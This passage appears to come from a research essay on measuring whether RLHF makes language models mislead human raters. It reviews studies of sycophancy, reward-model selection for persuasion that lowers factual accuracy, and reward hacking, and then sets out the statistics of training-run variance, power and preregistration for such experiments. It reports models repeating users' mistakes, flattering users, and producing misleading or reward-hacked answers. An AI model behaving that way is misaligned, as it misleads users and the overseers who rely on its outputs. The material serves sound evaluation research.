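In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) earlier ran best-of-n against the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) used to train Claude 2. They drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" preference model by adding to each conversation an explicit request for truthful answers, which changed what the model rewarded without retraining it.

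Selecting answers with the ordinary preference model consistently gave more sycophantic answers than selecting with the modified one. But compared with no selection, the ordinary model reduced two kinds of sycophancy: shifting an answer toward the user's suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly repeated the user's mistake and praised texts because the user liked them.

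The poem mistakes therefore fell under best-of-n and rose under reinforcement learning. This looks like an effect of training that selection doesn't produce, but it could also come from differences in setup, because the best-of-n arm started from a Claude 1.3 model, while the reinforcement learning arm started from a different checkpoint and used its own mix of prompts. The researchers left the interaction between preference model and optimizer to future work.

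Another of their experiments separates the limits of the starting model from the faults of the reward. They instructed the helpful-only model to endorse common misconceptions convincingly and sampled 4,096 answers for each. An ideal selector, which always prefers a truthful answer if there is one, still returned a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, because none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The Claude 2 preference model returned a sycophantic answer for about 75%, so it was responsible for about 50 of those 75 points.

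These figures come from a model told to mislead, so they are a stress test and not an estimate of ordinary behavior. Claude 2 also judged which answers were truthful. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd-workers, who had no internet access, to choose between sycophantic and truthful answers. The workers preferred the truthful ones less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This suggests that people share some of the preference model's weakness.

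### Selecting replies that persuade people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of selection on people directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. British adults gave their opinion on a political issue before and after talking with a language model instructed to change their mind. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the reward model picked the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates.

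In one part of the study, the researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 with best-of-n selection by the reward model, with supervised training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, with both, and with neither. A separate model with web search rated the accuracy of every factual claim, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Llama 3.1 models | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
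|---|---|---|
| Reward model selects replies | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Supervised training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Best-of-n selection made the models more persuasive and less accurate without updating their weights. It also added 1.15 factual claims per conversation. Conversations across the whole project averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. From that rough baseline, selection would raise the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about 0.9 to 1.2. That increase of more than a third is larger than the small drop in percentage accuracy suggests.

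Because the choice among 12 candidates was repeated at every turn, selection could be strong over a whole conversation. Each choice can add up to 1.6 nats of drift, and conversations averaged seven turns, so the total could reach about 11 nats. That is slightly more drift than a single choice among 60,000 answers can produce.

The false claims may not have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The reward model may have selected replies dense with factual claims, which may also contain more mistakes. A rise in persuasion and a fall in accuracy are therefore not enough to show that the model learned to lie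 effectively.

Selection had a much smaller effect on commercial models that were already extensively trained, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more uniform replies, which left less variation for the reward model to select from. That fits the covariance condition, since selection can't change a behavior that all the candidates share. A weak best-of-n result on a heavily trained model is therefore poor evidence that the reward model is harmless.

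This is strong evidence that a reward model trained on people's reactions can, through selection alone, change what people believe, with some loss of accuracy. It is less direct evidence about misleading outputs, because a political opinion usually can't be marked right or wrong, and nobody asked the participants whether they believed the particular claims that were false. The reward was also explicitly for persuasion, as in the Old Bailey experiment.

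### A best-of-n arm for the disputed study

Wen and colleagues report no best-of-n arm, so their results can't show whether their rewards would have selected misleading answers without PPO. Generating the answers for this arm would take little compute, since sixteen answers to each of 250 questions come to 4,000 answers and the language model needs no further training. Most of the cost would be paying raters.

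On the reading task, the experimenter could draw 16 arguments for the same wrong choice and show raters either a random one or the one the reward model scores highest. Since both arguments defend the same choice, the experimenter would not have to restrict the analysis afterward to questions that both arms get wrong. Repeating the selection with a reward model that has the full story would show how much of any rise in rater error depends on the missing text.

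The programming task allows a more precise test because its reward has only two values, depending on whether a program passes the two easiest tests. Many programs therefore tie for the top score, and the experimenter has to pick among them at random. Best-of-n then makes passing programs more common but doesn't change their relative frequencies. Exponential reweighting has the same effect, since it multiplies the weight of every passing program by the same amount. If half of the starting model's programs for a problem pass, neither method can move the model by more than $\log 2$, as in Beirami and colleagues' example.

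If the reward's preferences are the whole explanation, raters should approve wrong programs that pass both easy tests equally often, whether the programs come from the starting model or from the PPO model on the same problems. Any higher approval rate for the PPO model's programs would have to come from the training process. The tangled code that Wen and colleagues observed is a good case to test, because the reward never measured readability. The reward could have favored tangled code only if it was already more common among the starting model's passing programs than among its failing ones, which anyone with that model can check by counting.

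## How many training runs, raters and questions are needed

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so that arm has no training to repeat. In the other arms, the experimenter trains a model, and training again with the same settings would produce a somewhat different one. The false positive rate measured in those arms therefore depends partly on which training run, raters, questions and sampled answers the experimenter happened to use.

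### Four sources of variation

Suppose an experimenter compares two trained arms with $R$ training runs in each. The same $J$ raters judge wrong answers to the same $Q$ questions from both arms, giving $N$ verdicts per arm. The variance of the estimated difference in false positive rate is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma_S^2}{N}$$

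Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs with identical settings, if measured with unlimited raters and questions. $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_J$ describe how much the gap between the arms varies from question to question and from rater to rater, respectively. $\sigma_S$ is the noise in a single verdict on a single sampled output, which is close to 50 points when raters approve between a third and two thirds of the outputs. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a run that goes wrong only on certain questions.

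Adding questions or raters does not reduce the run term. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 5 points, this term alone gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 25} \approx 7.1$ points with one run per arm and $\sqrt{2 \times 25/5} \approx 3.2$ points with five. The table also includes the noise from single verdicts but ignores the question and rater terms.

| Standard error of the difference, in points | 100 verdicts per arm | 500 | 2,500 | Unlimited |
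|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run per arm | 10.0 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 3 runs | 8.2 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 runs | 7.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 10 runs | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Five runs with 100 verdicts each give a much better estimate than one run with 2,500. With one run per arm, the experimenter also can't estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, because run-to-run variation can't be separated from the difference between the arms.

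The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about one trained model, which it calls an artifact, from claims about the procedure that produced it. Showing that a particular released chatbot misleads people requires only that chatbot. The claim that RLHF makes models misleading is about a procedure, so testing it requires several models from separate training runs. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data, so that other researchers could make claims about procedures.

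### How much repeated runs differ

The best-known warnings about using too few training runs come from reinforcement learning in games and simulated robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and a t-test on the two averaged learning curves gave $p = 0.0016$, although the groups differed only by chance. There are 126 ways to split ten runs in half, and Henderson and colleagues don't say how they chose theirs, so the result shows that averages of five runs can differ a lot, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every reviewed paper in the field had used five seeds or fewer.

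In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. Published comparisons on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs. They found that a reliable confidence interval for the usual summary score, the median across games, required closer to 50 or 100. The published scores had probably ranked at least one pair of algorithms in the wrong order.

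Language-model training starts from pretrained weights and may be steadier than this. Some recent studies suggest that it is, at least for accuracy:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion one.
- *SD-Search* (2026) repeated two reinforcement-learning methods for answering questions by search, with five seeds each, and got a standard deviation of 0.8 points for both.
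- *PRIOR* (2026) trained a vision model three times from each of two starting points. The standard deviation was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other, so the two arms of an experiment may not be equally noisy.

Other work found much more variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting small differences between training recipes. When they retrained one recipe with new seeds, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any difference they had been interpreting. The sampling error on their 1,000 test questions, the only error most papers report, was about half as large as the error from training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends 16 runs per arm to establish a 5-point gain and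 about 99 for a 2-point gain. The usual sample-size formula gives these numbers if the standard deviation between runs is about 5 points.

Behavior seems to vary more than accuracy. In the code study, the standard deviations for two failure rates were 1.3 and 3.3 points, although accuracy hardly changed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a harmfulness score ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds in the most extreme case. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how far models agreed with a political party. The spread between seeds differed about sixfold across 15 combinations of model and training method, and DPO generally reduced the spread.

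*Why2Speak* (2026), the most relevant example, compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three runs for each. It scored how much a model's behavior depended on its reasoning.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

Each of the six results was statistically significant within its run. Comparing only the second run of each reward would have given a gap of 0.18, and comparing only the third would have given −0.05. The averages differ by 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054, so even three runs per reward are too few to tell which reward did better.

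None of these studies measured how often people approve wrong answers. Five points is a reasonable figure for planning an experiment on misleading outputs, but nobody has measured the real one. Single runs remain common because testing one model many times costs little compared with training it again, as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also cites cost as the reason that comparisons across training runs are rare.

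### The reward model is part of the run

In RLHF, the reward model is also trained. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models' accuracies on ordinary test data typically varied by less than a percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. During RLHF on the summarization task, the reward models disagreed more as the language model changed.

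An experimenter who fits one reward model and then runs PPO five times will underestimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, because all five runs can learn to exploit the same accidental flaw, which a second reward model trained on the same judgments might not have. Fitting a new reward model to the preference data for each run reduces this problem. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run share many of their errors, so refitting captures only part of the variation, and few experimenters can afford to repeat pretraining.

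### What the tests in the disputed study cover

Wen and colleagues describe one RLHF model for each reward and report no repeated runs. Their paired t-tests compare each rater's error rates on the two models' outputs and gave $p = 0.003$ for both reading experiments and $p = 0.049$ for programming.

A small *p*-value here means that other raters of the same kind, judging outputs from the same two models, would probably also make more mistakes after RLHF. Each rater judged a different handful of questions, so the spread between raters partly reflects which questions they got, and the tests therefore account for variation between questions to some extent. They don't measure variation between training runs. They also test the overall error rate, not the false positive rate, and don't compare the approval-trained model with the one trained on correctness.

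Each *p*-value implies a rough interval. With the task-specific reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points, give or take 10. In programming it rose by 14.4, give or take 14, so the interval only just excludes zero. With the Chatbot Arena reward it rose by 7.4, give or take 5, but single verdicts on 250 outputs per model should give a margin of about 9. The test may have used error rates from before the reweighting.

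The false positive rates need a separate calculation, because they come from only about 100 of the 250 questions, the ones that both models got wrong. With the task-specific reward, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of the rise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.410 \times 0.590}{100} + \frac{0.651 \times 0.349}{100}} \approx 0.068,$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 13 points. The rise of 24 points could thus be anything from 11 to 37.

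The comparison with the model trained on correctness is less precise. Raters judged that model's outputs on 160 questions. If the same 40% of questions remain, both models got about 64 wrong. The true number is probably lower, because training on correctness made the model right more often. Comparing 64 verdicts on that model with 100 on the approval-trained model gives a margin of error of about 15 points, or 17 if the comparison uses only the 64 shared questions for both models.

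| Comparison of false positive rates | Difference | Margin from verdicts alone | Margin if runs also vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward, after and before | 24.1 | ±13 | ±17 |
| Chatbot Arena reward, after and before | 23.5 | ±13 | ±16 |
| Programming, after and before (29.6% to 47.9%) | 18.3 | ±13 | ±16 |
| Approval-trained and truth-trained | No figure in the text | ±15 | ±21 |

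These margins assume one verdict per output. The reported total of 150 hours of human study supports that assumption, because judging each output once would take about 126 hours for the three main experiments and about 33 for the outputs of the truth-trained models, which leaves no time for second verdicts. The margins also don't account for both models answering the same questions, which should narrow them, or for each rater judging several outputs, which should widen them. The widening should be greatest in programming, where ten people supplied all the verdicts.

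In the last column, the before-and-after comparisons count run variation only once, because the starting model is a single fixed checkpoint. The intervals for all three rises still exclude zero, though the one for programming does so narrowly. The gap between the two trained arms includes run variation from both, so it would have to exceed 21 points for its interval to exclude zero. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that raters approved more wrong answers after training, but weaker evidence that the choice of reward was responsible.

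The false positive rate rose in all three models that Wen and colleagues trained against imperfect rewards, which counts in their favor. The three increases differ by less than verdict noise alone would usually produce, so they show no sign of large variation between runs. But three results are too few to rule it out. If they were repeats of one experiment, the 95% upper limit on the standard deviation of the increases would be about 20 points, and they are not really repeats because they come from two tasks and three rewards.

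### The same standard for the critics

Chandna and colleagues also don't report how much results varied between repeated runs of their corrected set-up. Each run took three days, they could do only one at a time, and they often waited days for access to the processors.

The paper's main result is a gap of about 22 points in accuracy between full and shortened stories. With a 5-point standard deviation between runs, the margin of error on that gap is 14 points, so variation between runs alone is unlikely to explain it.

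Their finding that reward hacking disappeared under the new model and prompts is much less secure. They count something as hacking only if accuracy falls, and even in the original set-up it fell by only about 2 points. A single run can't distinguish a 2-point fall from no fall. If runs vary by 5 points, it would take about 50 runs from one fixed checkpoint to show that training lowers accuracy by 2 points. A fall of that size could even depend on whether the model ended up always answering "A" or always answering "B".

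### Power

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. For two arms with the same spread between runs, the usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta$ is about 2.8. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used 90% power and found that they needed about 11 runs per arm for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

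Misleading outputs may be an easier case, because the effects in dispute are large. With $\sigma_{\text{run}} = 5$, the formula gives one run per arm to detect a 20-point difference. This is too few, because one run gives no estimate of the spread between runs, and a t-test on so few runs needs a larger gap to reach significance. Correcting for this raises the requirement to three runs per arm for 20 points, six for 10 points and 17 for 5 points. These counts assume that unlimited raters judge each run's outputs, so a real study needs more runs.

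They also assume that the experimenter knows $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, but a few pilot runs give only a rough estimate of it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's standard deviation of 4.4 points comes from three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Since the required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, the upper end would require about 140 times as many runs as the lower. With six pilot runs, this ratio falls to about 15. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) based its recommendations on six runs of a speech model, and so describes those recommendations as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The same study found that the required number of runs more than doubled between two amounts of training data, so a figure from another project is a poor substitute for a pilot.

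A large number of outputs does not guarantee statistical power. Naboulsi's main test had 43,200 answers but only twelve checkpoints, and its power was 73%. With fifteen checkpoints, power rose to 83%.

### Analysis with few runs

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of the arm while allowing for chance differences between runs, questions and raters. For approval of wrong answers it could take the form

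$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{approve}) = \mu + \beta\,\text{arm} + u_{\text{run}} + u_{\text{question}} + u_{\text{rater}}$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of interest and each $u$ is a random shift with an average of zero. Without $u_{\text{run}}$, the software would treat 1,000 verdicts on five models as if they came from 1,000 separately trained models. The analysis should also let the effect of the arm vary between questions and between raters, since those are the $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_J$ in the variance formula.

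Naboulsi fitted a model of this kind to the fabricated citations, with random shifts for each checkpoint and each question. A more complex version also let the effects vary between model families, but the software could not estimate that variation properly from only three families. Five runs per arm can cause the same problem. With so few runs, the software can easily estimate the variation between them as zero, which makes the interval far too narrow.

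A simpler method is safer with few runs. The experimenter calculates one false positive rate per run and compares the two sets of five rates with a t-test. This treats the questions and raters as fixed, so it needs a companion analysis. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap repeatedly resamples the study's seeds and test questions with replacement, recomputes the result each time and uses the spread as the uncertainty. It could easily be extended to resample raters too. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs, so the method is unreliable for very small studies.

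Pairing can also reduce noise. In Sellam and colleagues' paired design, each model that receives an intervention has a counterpart from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the differences between checkpoints cancel. An experimenter could also pair runs by reward model, using the first fitted reward model for the first run of every arm, the second for the second, and so on. Giving two PPO runs the same seed probably helps less, because the models soon write different answers once the rewards differ.

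### Choices made after seeing the results

Picking the most striking checkpoint from a training run exaggerates the effect. Suppose the false positive rate stays constant throughout a run, and an experimenter measures it at ten checkpoints with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 8 points too high on average. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem in published work on Atari, where some papers reported the maximum score during training and others the final score. When they used the maximum score for an older algorithm, it scored far above a newer one that had reportedly beaten it. Henderson and colleagues describe the related practice of reporting only the best few runs.

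An experiment on misleading outputs should choose checkpoints by a rule that doesn't use the human verdicts, such as a fixed training reward or number of steps, and apply it to every run. But *SimHack* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one recipe can begin reward hacking at different times. A fixed step may therefore fall before the change in some runs and after it in others. If three runs rise by 30 points and two don't rise at all, the average rise is 18 points, which matches none of the runs. The experimenter should show every run separately and rate at least two preset checkpoints from each.

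A study also needs a rule for handling failed runs. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs scored within 0.2 points of each other. If they had discarded the third as a failure, they would have concluded that training noise was negligible.

Testing several outcomes creates a similar problem. If nothing has changed, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. For Wen and colleagues' three tests, the adjusted *p*-values are 0.009 for both reading experiments and 0.049 for programming, all below 0.05. The stricter Bonferroni method would multiply all three *p*-values by three, raising the one for programming to 0.147.

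Preregistration means publishing the study plan before collecting the data. Naboulsi's plan, for example, fixed the hypotheses, the statistical models, the exclusion rules, the correction for multiple tests and the titles the paper would carry if the results were null. A published digital fingerprint of the 900 questions proves that nobody changed them after seeing the answers. The plan also settled which of two versions of the statistical model would supply the reported *p*-value. An early draft had reported whichever of two ways of coding the training stage came out significant, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9.75%. The final version required both to agree. Naboulsi departed from the plan several times and published a list of the departures.

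The plan for a study of misleading outputs should also specify whether "unsure" counts as approval, which questions enter the false positive rate, and when to exclude a rater. Each choice could change the result by several points.

### A worked minimum design

Suppose the language model and the reward model both see the full stories in the reading task. Three arms start from the same checkpoint, which has had only supervised training. The first arm trains on the reward model's score, the second on that score only when the answer is right, and the third on shuffled scores. Each arm has five runs, and the arms share five separately fitted reward models.

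The main comparison is between the approval-trained arm and the arm whose reward requires a correct answer. The variance formula gives the precision of this comparison, but it uses assumed standard deviations that a pilot study should check.

| Source | Assumed standard deviation | Number | Contribution to variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 5 points | 5 per arm | $2 \times 25/5 = 10$ |
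| Questions | 20 points | 200 | $400/200 = 2$ |
| Raters | 10 points | 40 | $100/40 = 2.5$ |
| Single verdicts | 50 points | 1,000 per arm | $2 \times 2500/1000 = 5$ |

The total variance is 19.5, so the standard error is about 4.4 points. With five runs per arm, the 95% margin is about 10 points, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points instead of 5, the detectable difference grows to about 22 points.

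The 200 questions are ones that the starting model and every trained run get wrong. Finding them takes an answer key and a large pool of questions, but no raters. If one question in ten qualifies, the pool needs 2,000. Raters also judge answers to 200 questions that every model gets right, which gives the true positive rate. Without these questions, a rater could score perfectly by rejecting every answer.

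Fifteen trained models with 400 answers each require 6,000 verdicts. The starting model answers each question twice, which adds 800. At three minutes per verdict, the rating takes 340 hours, or eight and a half hours for each of 40 raters. No rater has to see the same question twice. At Wen and colleagues' rates for the reading task, the raters would earn at most $20,400. If each run takes as long as Chandna and colleagues' did, the fifteen runs would occupy eight high-end graphics processors for 45 days.

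The plan's primary test compares the approval-trained arm with the arm that requires a right answer. The experimenter compares the approval-trained arm with the shuffled-score arm only if the primary test succeeds, so neither test needs a correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis includes every run that finishes training, even if the resulting model always answers with the same letter.

A team with less computing time could train three runs per arm and keep the same 400 questions. That version needs 27 days of training and 220 hours of rating, and it can detect a difference of about 20 points.
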